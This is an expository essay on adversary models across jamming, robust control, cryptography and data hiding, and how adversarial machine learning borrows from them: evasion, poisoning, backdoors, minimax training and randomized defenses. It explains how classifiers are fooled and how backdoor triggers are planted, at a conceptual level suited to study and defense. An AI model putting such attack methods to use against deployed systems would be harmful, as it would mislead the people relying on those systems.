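# Adversary models in jamming, robust control, cryptography and data hiding, and what adversarial machine learning owes to them

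## What an adversary model specifies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates the field's first papers to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. The field became large only after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that the best image-recognition programs of the time would mislabel a photograph after a change that a person could hardly see. Those programs were built with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so "before deep learning" here means roughly before 2013.

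Long before that date, engineers and mathematicians in four other fields were working out what an intelligent opponent can and cannot do.

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of signals to disrupt or deceive a radio or radar receiver. Engineers who study it calculate how much two parties can still communicate while a jammer transmits on their channel, and how each side should allocate its power.

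Control theory studies devices that steer a machine by feedback, such as an autopilot that measures an aircraft's attitude and moves its control surfaces. Robust control is the branch that seeks guarantees that hold for every disturbance and modelling error within stated limits.

Cryptography protects messages against people who intercept or tamper with them. A modern cryptographer writes down what the attacker can see and compute, then tries to prove that no such attacker succeeds, often assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

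Data hiding places information inside an ordinary carrier such as a picture or a recording. In steganography the sender wants nobody to notice that a message exists, while in watermarking the owner wants a mark that can still be detected after someone tries to remove it.

### Classifiers and attacks on them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. To a computer, a grey-scale image is a list x of n numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. If the score is positive, the answer is, for example, "stop sign", and if it is negative, the answer is "something else". The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is flat for a linear classifier. A neural network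 computes a more complicated score and its boundary bends, but an attack on either kind of classifier depends on how far the input lies from the boundary and in which direction. Training means choosing the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gets labelled examples wrong.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a learned model err. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They took an image x that the network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r such that the network gave x + r that label while every pixel stayed within the permitted range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the solution. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change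 was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the network labelled pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The definition has lasted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a natural-looking input x̃ for which the distance ‖x − x̃‖ to a real example x is very small.

The usual reference for the wider vocabulary is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current final edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Evasion happens at the time of use, when the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The edition's glossary does not require the change to be small, which suits malicious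 software better than photographs, because a virus has to keep working after the change but does not have to pass for the original file.

Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or alters some training examples, and in model poisoning tampers with the model's parameters directly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses poisoning to teach the model to react to a chosen pattern, such as a small white square, and then puts that pattern into an input once the model is deployed.

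In model extraction, an attacker submits chosen queries to a model and reconstructs all or part of it from the outputs, without altering the model. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a breach of privacy because the model's owner meant to keep the parameters secret.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on agents, AI systems that take actions of their own, but is still arranged by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

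### Goal, knowledge, access and resources

An adversary model specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A system is secure or insecure only relative to such a model, because the same system may withstand one attacker and fail immediately against another.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on availability (other people can no longer use the system properly), integrity (the system gives answers that suit the attacker) and privacy. For generative models they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model will produce. Biggio and Roli also distinguish attackers who want one particular input misclassified from those who will accept any input, and attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. At a door with face recognition,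 a wanted man who only has to avoid being identified has an easier task than an intruder who has to be identified as the director.

An adversary model specifies the attacker's knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but defenders test against them because a white-box attack is the closest they can get to a worst case in an experiment.

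A "black-box" attacker also knows more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data it learned from and what kind of change might affect it. That can be enough to build a substitute model, find attacks that work on it, and use them on the original classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen such transfer. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, made adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network then got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

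Access is what the attacker can interact with. Vassilev and colleagues list training data, labels, model parameters, source code, inputs at the time of use, and queries. Access is separate from knowledge, though the two are easily confused. Someone who has downloaded a published model knows every weight in it, but may be able to influence a camera that runs the same model only by sticking something on a road sign.

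Resources specify how large a change the attacker can make, how many queries it can send, and how much computing time it can use. Neither Biggio and Roli nor the NIST taxonomy gives resources a separate heading. Both include such limits under capability or in descriptions of individual attacks. For black-box evasion, for instance, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A separate heading is useful for comparison with the older fields, where a typical theorem describes how the outcome changes as the attacker's resources grow.

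The table fills in the four parts for an attack on an image classifier and for one typical case from each older field.

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of an image classifier | A wrong label | All parameters (white-box) or almost none (black-box) | The pixels of the input, perhaps queries | Size of the change, number of queries, computing time |
| Jammer against a radio link | Errors at the receiver | The frequency band and type of signal, but not the secret key | Can add a signal to the channel | Transmitting power |
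| Disturbance on an aircraft | None of its own; the engineer assumes the largest possible deviation | Treated as complete | Forces on the airframe, errors in the sensors | Total energy of the disturbance |
| Codebreaker | Any information about the message | The method of encryption, but not the key | Intercepted messages, perhaps encryptions of chosen texts | Computing time |
| Pirate removing a watermark | A good copy in which the detector finds no mark | Perhaps the method, but not the key | A marked copy, perhaps a working detector | Number of queries, loss of quality the copy can bear |

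### Adversaries, noise and indifferent nature

One row of the table gives an adversary model for a gust of wind, even though wind has no goals or knowledge. Separating three sources of trouble that a camera reading road signs might meet helps explain why engineers do this.

The sensor adds random noise to each pixel. The engineer knows the noise's probability distribution or can measure it, and so can estimate how often the classifier will fail on average. Fog, faded paint and unfamiliar street lighting are harder, because the engineer may have no probabilities for them. But the fog would be the same if the car carried a different classifier, and with enough driving data the engineer can learn what fog does. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers misled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, in a pattern computed to have that effect. Had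 the defender installed another classifier, the researchers could have computed another pattern. This dependence on the design distinguishes an adversary from noise or fog, and it makes past failures a poor guide to future ones.

By that test, the gust is indifferent nature. The engineer treats it as an adversary for convenience, because a guarantee against the worst disturbance of a given energy covers every real disturbance of that energy without requiring probabilities. The resulting design is cautious, and the aircraft may give up some performance to guard against a gust that never comes.

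Real attackers can fall well short of the worst case. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples for which a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had given uncertain results. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the fraudsters had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation. Worst-case analysis bounds what such attackers could do but does not predict their actual behaviour.

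### Random and worst-case changes of a linear score

For a linear score with weights w, we can calculate how much the effects of noise and an adversary differ. If we add a change δ of length ε to an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so that n = 10,000, the score changes by w·δ. This equals ε‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between δ and w, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.

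An attacker who knows w chooses a change in the same direction as w or the opposite one. The cosine is then 1 or −1, and the score moves by ε‖w‖, the most that any change of length ε can move it.

A change δ in a random direction is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so its average effect is zero. The typical size of the effect depends on the cosine of the angle between δ and w. If w lies along one of n perpendicular axes, the squared cosines between δ and the axes add up to 1, and each averages 1/n because all directions are equally likely. The typical cosine is therefore 1/√n, and the score moves by about ε‖w‖/√n. With n = 10,000, the worst-case effect is 100 times larger than the typical random one.

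Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, so that ‖w‖ = 1, and the image scores 0.5 above the boundary. The attacker shifts each pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its weight. This is little more than one level in an ordinary 256-level digital image, too small a change for anyone to see. Over 10,000 pixels, it lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5, down to the boundary. Random noise of the same length moves the score by about 0.005. To move it by 0.5, the noise would have to change each pixel by about half the range from black to white, and even then (ignoring the limits at black and white) the image would cross the boundary only about one time in six.

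Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made essentially this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but they capped the change to each pixel at ε instead of capping the change's total length. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, the worst change moves the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. They called this "accidental steganography", in which a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can outweigh everything visible in the picture.

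The factor √n has also been proved for linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that they tolerate random noise about √n times larger than the smallest adversarial change, up to constants. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between random noise and a full attack, where the attacker can optimise only within m directions drawn at random. The change then has to be about √(n/m) times the smallest adversarial one. With n = 10,000, optimising within 100 random directions reduces the factor from 100 to 10.

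The formula is only a guide for neural networks, because they are not linear, but the measurements of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that it is a fair one. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label. We shouldn't expect the ratio of sixteen to match the square root of 784, which is 28, more closely, since there were ten classes and the noise caused errors on only about half of the images.

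Training against noise is therefore poor preparation for an adversary, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this. Their normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise, of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack, left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples, which they describe as a game against an attacker who seeks the largest error, cut it to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure is for an attack computed in a single step, and the same network could well do worse against later attacks that take many steps.

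## Minimax and the order of moves

A carmaker that sells cars with a road-sign classifier moves first, because an attacker can buy a car, study the classifier and then design a sticker to mislead it. The attacker moves first if the sticker is already on the sign when the carmaker sends out an update. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, lets us calculate how much the order of moves matters. The calculation is simplest in a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

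### Two filters and two attacks

Suppose a defender can install spam filter A or B, and a spammer can use attack 1 or 2. The table gives the defender's loss, which here is the share of spam that gets through.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Filter B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A spammer who sees the filter first uses attack 2 against filter A, for a loss of 0.6, or attack 1 against filter B, for a loss of 0.5. The defender therefore installs B. The minimax value, the smallest loss the defender can guarantee when the attacker moves last, is 0.5. If the spammer must choose first, the defender answers attack 1 with A and loses 0.1, or answers attack 2 with B and loses 0.2. The spammer therefore chooses attack 2, and the maximin value, the largest loss the attacker can guarantee when the defender moves last, is 0.2.

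Moving last never hurts in a zero-sum game. Write L(d, a) for the loss when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a. The lowest loss the defender could reach against a is at most L(d, a), and the highest loss the attacker could cause against d is at least L(d, a). This holds for every pair, so

max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Where one exists, the two values are equal. The filter game has no saddle point if both sides make fixed choices. If the defender chooses B, the spammer prefers attack 1. The defender then prefers A, which makes the spammer prefer attack 2, and the defender then prefers B again.

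The defender can break the circle with a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities. If each message goes through filter A with probability p, the average loss is 0.5 − 0.4p under attack 1 and 0.2 + 0.4p under attack 2. Both losses equal 0.35 when p = 3/8. A spammer who chooses between the attacks by tossing a fair coin also causes an average loss of 0.35, whichever filter is running. These two mixed strategies form a saddle point, so the order of moves no longer matters.

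The spammer may know the probability 3/8 but must not see which filter will check a message. If the spammer does see this, the average loss is 3/8 × 0.6 + 5/8 × 0.5, or about 0.54, and the defender would have done better to use B every time.

### Von Neumann's theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a saddle point, with equal minimax and maximin values, if the players can randomize. As Jose and Kulkarni (2018) explain in *Shannon meets von Neumann*, each player chooses a probability distribution over a finite list of options, and the payoff is the expected loss pᵀLq, where p and q are the two distributions and L is the table of losses.

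When the players have infinitely many choices, the order of moves can matter even if they mix. Suppose each side names a whole number, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker's number is larger and 0 otherwise. However the defender mixes, an attacker who knows the probabilities can name a number so large that the defender almost never reaches it. The defender can do the same to the attacker, so the minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is 0. Gaps of this kind also occur in learning theory. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) traces the failure of a natural proof to the lack of a minimax equilibrium in an infinite game between a learner and an adversary.

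### Statistics as a game against nature

Abraham Wald applied minimax to statistics in work published between 1939 and 1950, and from 1945 he explicitly connected it to von Neumann's games. In Wald's game, the statistician picks a decision rule, which turns data into a decision, and nature picks the true state of the world. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss over the random data. The minimax rule is the one whose highest risk across all states is lowest.

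A mixed strategy for nature is a probability distribution over states. The least favourable distribution is the one for which the smallest achievable loss is highest. Under conditions like von Neumann's, the minimax rule is also a best rule against that distribution. In the filter game, suppose nature makes a share q of the spam kind 1. Filter A then has a loss of 0.6 − 0.5q, and filter B has a loss of 0.2 + 0.3q. A defender who knows q picks the filter with the smaller loss. That smaller loss is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 0.35, so this is the least favourable distribution.

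In a textbook example, the minimax rule gives up accuracy on lopsided poll questions to gain a little on evenly split ones. A pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question, X of them say yes, and the loss is the squared error of the estimated share. The minimax estimate, (X + 5)/110, has an average squared error of about 0.0021 whatever the true share. The obvious estimate, X/100, has an average squared error of 0.0025 when the true share is one half but only 0.0009 when it is one tenth.

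Wald conceded that nature can hardly want to maximise anyone's risk. He argued that statisticians may still reasonably act as if nature wanted this, because they do not know its choice.

### Huber's clipped test

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a series of readings has an average of 0 or 1, and the readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The standard test multiplies likelihood ratios, each of which compares how probable a reading is under the two hypotheses. The logarithm of the ratio for a reading x is x − 1/2, so the test adds these logarithms and chooses 1 if the total is positive. If the true average is 0, a hundred good readings add up to about −50. But if one of them is recorded as 1,000, it contributes 999.5 and reverses the result. Wald's sequential test, which collects readings until the evidence is strong enough, has the same weakness. *Huber-robust likelihood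 ratio tests* (2024) points out that one ratio close to zero or infinity can ruin the product.

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, assumed that the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of one of the two models. In one kind of neighbourhood, a reading comes from the model with probability 1 − ε and from anywhere with probability ε. Huber looked for the least favourable pair, which consists of the distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. Up to a constant factor, their likelihood ratio is the original one with a floor and a ceiling. The best test for this pair therefore clips the original ratio, and no other distributions in the neighbourhoods can make that test do worse. If the engineer clips the logarithm of the ratio at −1.5 and 1.5, the bad reading adds only 1.5, while the other 99 still add up to about −42.

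Later statisticians extended the result. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* finds least favourable pairs for densities that lie between an upper and a lower bound. Quang, in *Robust Sequential Testing*, proved that a sequential test built on Huber's pair is minimax in the limit of small contamination.

Adversarial machine learning borrowed some of this theory directly. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) considers an attacker who can move every input by at most ε and a defender who can divide the inputs between two classes in any way. The attack replaces each class's distribution with a nearby one, so the distributions the attacker can produce form neighbourhoods like Huber's. Using tools that Huber and Volker Strassen developed for robust tests, Pydi and Jog prove that the lowest error under attack equals the lowest ordinary error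 on the hardest pair of distributions the attacker can produce. They also prove that a saddle point exists without mixing.

For example, let two equally common classes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and 1. A boundary at 0 gets about 16% of inputs wrong. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 shifts the centres towards the boundary, to −0.5 and 0.5, and raises the error to 31%. Neither the defender nor the attacker can do better by changing only their own choice.

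### The minimax training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a robust network as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the set of allowed changes and E for the average over the data. The attacker moves last, knowing the parameters and the image. The paper says that formulations of this type have a long history, "going back to Wald", in robust optimisation, the search for decisions that hold up under every disturbance in a given set.

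In practice, training alternates between the two players. For each image, the program takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to S whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the two-player game as the starting point for many algorithms.

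If the inner maximum is small, no allowed change can do much damage. But a search for the maximum finds only a lower bound on it, because it may miss a worse change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that searches of the same kind will not find anything much worse, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a far higher loss may exist. In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020), Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues treat the same problem as a special case of a game from control theory, and they also note that the adversary can only approximate the worst case.

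Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, but the formula defines only a minimax value and does not imply that a saddle point exists. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply when the defender chooses a single network and the attacker a single change per image, because neither side is randomizing over a finite list of options. The usual extensions to infinite sets require the loss to be convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's. Convex means that the loss at the average of two choices is never more than the average of their losses, and concave means that it is never less.

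A deep network violates both conditions. Exchanging two of its internal units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Averaging the old and new parameters makes the two units identical, so the averaged network may do worse than either version. A model with one parameter shows the problem on the attacker's side. Suppose the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². The loss is 1 if the attacker moves last, since the defender's best choice is θ = 0, but it is 0 if the defender moves last, since θ can then match δ.

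Theorists recover saddle points by giving the defender more freedom. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) allow every measurable rule that assigns probabilities to the classes, which covers practically any rule one could write down. Saddle points exist for that game, but Kim and Kwon describe the version with neural networks as "not crystal clear". They also bound the extra loss from learning with only n examples. In general, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) for inputs of d ≥ 3 dimensions, which is too slow to be useful for images unless the data occupy far fewer dimensions.

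Even in the unrestricted game, ordinary training can fail to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack, because it minimises a smoother substitute for the number of errors, usually a convex one. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, recalls that no convex substitute works for every distribution under attack. In the standard counterexample, two equally common classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A score that is slightly negative at the centre and slightly positive everywhere else can bring a typical convex loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. But the attacker can make every answer wrong by moving points to the centre or away from it, while a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right half the time. Frank adds that such distributions are rather atypical.

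### Mixing classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that a defender of image classifiers can gain from mixing, as the defender did with the spam filters, if the attacker is penalized for every change. In the bell-curve example, such an attacker moves only the inputs near enough to 0 to cross it. The inputs that then appear just to the right of the boundary all come from the left-hand class, so the defender should reverse the answers there, and the attacker then needs a new attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that the two sides never settle on fixed choices, and that a suitable mixture of two classifiers beats any single one.

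Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. But in 2022 Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag built a stronger attack on randomised ensembles and found them more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise. In its example, one class sits at 0, the other is split between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by 1. One classifier recognises the second class only on the left, and another recognises it only on the right. Under attack, each is wrong every time, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss is wrong only three times in four. A fixed classifier that always names the first class does better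 still, since it is wrong only half the time, so mixing helped because the defender had just two classifiers to choose from.

Their stronger, general theorem shows that the minimax and maximin values are equal if the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, and the defender can use any probability distribution over parameter settings. The theorem covers many neural networks, but the defender may need to mix a great many networks. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures improved accuracy under attack by a little over one percentage point, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

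Finding the best mixture is hard for both sides. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that an optimal random attack on a finite set of classifiers needs only a limited number of fixed attacks. It also proves that the robustness problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that several general algorithms for finding mixed equilibria do not apply, because they assume the players' moves are unconstrained.

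*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that a defender who picks one classifier at random from a set never does worse under attack than the worst classifier in the set, while averaging the classifiers' scores can do worse than every one of them. The defender may not need fresh randomness for each input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to draw the random numbers in advance and let the resulting classifiers vote, which gives a fixed classifier.

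### Is minimax too pessimistic?

The case for minimax makes five assumptions, each open to challenge. It assumes that the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss, sees the design before acting, finds the best response, and uses only attacks included in the model, and that the defender has no reliable probabilities for what the attacker will do.

Attackers' and defenders' interests are seldom exactly opposed. A spammer earns money from sales and gains nothing when a filter discards a legitimate invoice. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that Michael Brückner and colleagues therefore object to zero-sum models as "overly pessimistic". But a minimax guarantee still holds against an attacker with other aims. Without the zero-sum assumption, the minimax theorem fails and equilibria become harder to compute.

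The assumption that the attacker moves last is easier to defend. Dasgupta and Collins note that the learner usually publishes a classifier, which the adversary can then observe. The minimax value overstates the danger when the attacker has to commit before seeing the classifier.

It is more doubtful that real attackers find the best response. Pinot and colleagues call it "highly unrealistic" that someone could alter every image a car's camera might receive on any trip. The fraudsters mentioned earlier, who cropped and blurred their web pages, used attacks that were far from optimal. Still, a deployed system may face better attacks than its designers knew of.

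Minimax can be too optimistic if the set of allowed attacks is too narrow. For example, a network trained against small changes to each pixel has no guarantee against an attacker who rotates the picture.

Bayesians assign probabilities to whatever they are uncertain about, so they object most strongly to the claim that the defender has no probabilities for the attacker's choice. If experience suggests that 90% of spammers use attack 1, filter A loses 0.15 on average, while the minimax mixture loses 0.35, so ignoring the evidence more than doubles the loss. Dasgupta and Collins describe models that use such evidence by giving the learner a probability distribution over types of attacker. Robustness can also lower accuracy on ordinary data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, for a range of attack sizes, a classifier that learns at the best possible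 rate on ordinary data cannot also do so under attack.

But the 90% describes spammers who faced the old filter. Once A is in place, they have a reason to switch to attack 2, which raises the loss to 0.6. A Bayesian who expects this will predict the spammers' best response to each filter and arrive at the minimax choice. The objection is therefore much stronger against Wald's use of minimax than against its use in security, because nature does not react to the statistician's rule.

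In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss any available choice would have given in the same circumstances. Suppose defence C loses 0.91 in a rare mass attack and 0.01 on other days, while defence D loses 0.90 and 0.50. Minimax selects D, which loses 0.01 less in the mass attack but 0.49 more on every other day. The largest regret is 0.01 for C and 0.49 for D, so Savage's rule selects C, as most people would.

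Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that when options are ranked by their largest regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Filters A and B each have a largest regret of 0.4. If we add a third filter that stops attack 2 completely but lets through 90% of the spam under attack 1, A's largest regret rises to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.4. B now looks better, although both filters stop as much spam as before.

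## The jammer with limited power

A jammer can choose its frequencies, timing and type of signal, but its transmitter has limited power. Engineers have worked out in detail how a jammer should divide that power, and the answer depends heavily on what the sender and receiver do.

Military engineers call jamming an electronic countermeasure (ECM), and the techniques that protect a radio or radar against it electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM). Noise jamming drowns the wanted signal in interference. Deception gives the receiver a false signal that looks genuine. An aircraft can drop chaff, a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes. A repeater jammer records a radar pulse and sends it back late, so that the radar shows an aircraft at the wrong distance.

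By the end of the Second World War, both sides were jamming on a large scale. Scholtz (1982), in *The Origins of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, reports that every Allied heavy bomber on the German front, except the Pathfinders that marked targets, carried at least two jammers. The Allies were using 2,000 tons of chaff a month. By one estimate, as many as 90% of Germany's available electronic engineers were at one time working, unsuccessfully, on protection against jamming.

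### Spread spectrum

Spread spectrum, the main defence that grew out of this work, means transmitting over a much wider band than the message needs, in a pattern that looks random but the receiver can reproduce. In frequency hopping, the transmitter jumps from one frequency to another many times a second. The receiver jumps with it, but the jammer doesn't know which frequency comes next.

Scholtz measures the protection by the number of non-interfering signal formats the transmitter might be using. For a simple frequency hopper, this is roughly the duration of a hop times the width of the band. A radio that stays on each frequency for a millisecond and hops over 10 megahertz has about 10,000 formats. The jammer must either guess which one is in use or spread its power over all of them.

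Direct-sequence transmission, another form of spread spectrum, multiplies each bit by a rapid secret pattern of +1s and −1s. (Some watermarks hide a mark in a picture in much the same way.) The receiver multiplies by the same pattern again, which cancels it because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The jamming signal is multiplied only once, so it becomes something like random noise and largely averages out. Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein calculate in *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (1982) that a pattern of n steps per bit improves the ratio of signal to jamming by a factor of n. With 200 steps per bit, a jammer using nine times the signal's energy causes only about one or two errors per million bits.

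Spreading works against a jammer because the jammer's total power is fixed. It does not help against thermal noise, which is equally strong in every part of the band, however wide the band is.

It also works only while the pattern stays secret, and a pattern that looks random can still be easy to predict. A common circuit, the linear feedback shift register, can produce a sequence of about 10³⁰ bits from a 100-bit register. But as Pickholtz and colleagues point out, anyone who observes 198 consecutive bits can compute the rest by solving 198 linear equations.

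### The partial-band jammer

Suppose a frequency hopper sends one bit per hop. It transmits on one of two frequencies, which stand for 0 and 1, and the receiver picks the frequency with more energy. Let γ be the energy of a received bit divided by the jammer's power per unit of bandwidth when the jammer spreads its power evenly over the whole band. If the jammer is ten times as strong as the signal and the bandwidth is 1,000 times the bit rate, then γ = 100.

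If the jammer spreads its noise over the whole band and there is no other noise, the receiver gets a bit wrong with probability ½exp(−γ/2). At γ = 100, that is about 10⁻²².

The jammer can instead put all its power into a fraction ρ of the band. A hop then lands in the jammed part with probability ρ, but the noise there is 1/ρ times as dense, so the ratio falls from γ to ργ. The average error rate becomes

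(ρ/2) exp(−ργ/2).

A larger ρ hits more hops but does less damage to each. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρ = 2/γ, and the error rate is then 1/(eγ), where e is about 2.718. If γ is below 2, the jammer should cover the whole band. At γ = 100, it should cover 2% of the band. The receiver gets about 18% of the bits in that part wrong, so the overall error rate is 0.0037, about nineteen orders of magnitude higher than under full-band noise of the same total power.

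The jammer needs to know γ to choose ρ exactly, but a rough estimate is enough. If it covers twice the best fraction, it causes about 26% fewer errors than it would at the best fraction, and if it covers half, about 18% fewer.

S. W. Houston published this analysis in 1975. *Coding for Fast Frequency Hopped Spread-Spectrum Communications to Ensure Anti-Jam Protection* (Mark and Stüber, 1986) reproduces Houston's constants, which for binary signals are 0.3679 (1/e) and 2. A stronger transmitter is therefore a poor remedy. Against full-band noise, γ has to be about 22 for one error in 100,000 bits. Against the worst partial-band jammer, it has to be about 37,000, or 1,700 times the power. Engineers give such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 3 dB is roughly a factor of 2. A factor of 1,700 is about 32 dB. *On the Capacity of Channels With Unknown Interference* (Hegde,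 Stark and Teneketzis, 1987) puts the typical loss at 30 to 40 dB.

### Tones

A jammer can cause more errors by replacing the noise with tones, which are pure signals at single frequencies. A tone slightly stronger than the signal, placed on the frequency that stands for the wrong bit, causes an error every time. The jammer therefore makes as many such tones as its power allows and puts at most one in each pair of frequencies. The error rate is 1/γ, compared with 1/(eγ) for the most effective noise.

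*FH/MFSK Performance in Multitone Jamming* (Levitt, 1985) puts this advantage at 4.3 dB, so a tone jammer can do the same damage as a noise jammer with a little over a third of the power. If the transmitter sends four bits at a time by choosing among 16 frequencies, the advantage grows to 10.5 dB, or about a factor of 11. Using a larger set of frequencies protects against noise but makes tone jamming more effective, because a tone on any of the 15 wrong frequencies can corrupt the symbol.

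### Sending each bit several times

Andrew Viterbi and Irwin Jacobs showed, also in 1975, that the transmitter can recover most of what a partial-band jammer has gained. The transmitter splits each bit's energy among L copies sent on different hops, so the jammer has to spoil many hops to spoil one bit.

The calculation is easiest for tones. If the receiver can tell which copies the jammer has hit, it makes an error only when a tone lands on the wrong frequency in all L copies. Each copy lasts 1/L of the bit's duration and therefore needs a frequency slot L times as wide. The band holds fewer of these wider slots, so the jammer's tones cover a larger share of them and spoil any one copy with probability L/γ. The error rate is therefore (L/γ)^L. At γ = 100, it falls from 0.01 with one copy to 0.0004 with two, 3 × 10⁻⁷ with five and 10⁻¹⁰ with ten. It is lowest at L = γ/e, or about 37 copies,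 where it is e^(−37), or 10⁻¹⁶. Beyond that, extra copies raise the error rate because each one becomes too easy to hit.

Against partial-band noise, the error rate with the best amount of repetition is at most ½exp(−γ/4). It again falls exponentially as the signal gets stronger. The exponent is half as large as under full-band noise, so the transmitter now needs only about twice as much power as it would against full-band noise.

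| Jamming of binary signals | Error rate at γ = 20 | Error rate at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole band | 0.00002 | 10⁻²² |
| Noise over the worst fraction | 0.018 | 0.0037 |
| Tones | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Noise over the worst fraction, best repetition (upper bound) | 0.003 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Tones, best repetition | 0.0006 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

A designer who tests only against noise can choose the wrong alphabet. Levitt bounds the error rate for several alphabets, each with the best repetition. At γ = 20, going from 4 frequencies to 32 lowers the bound under partial-band noise from about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, but raises the bound under tone jamming from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻². Of the alphabets Levitt examined, the one with 4 frequencies does best against the most damaging tone jammer.

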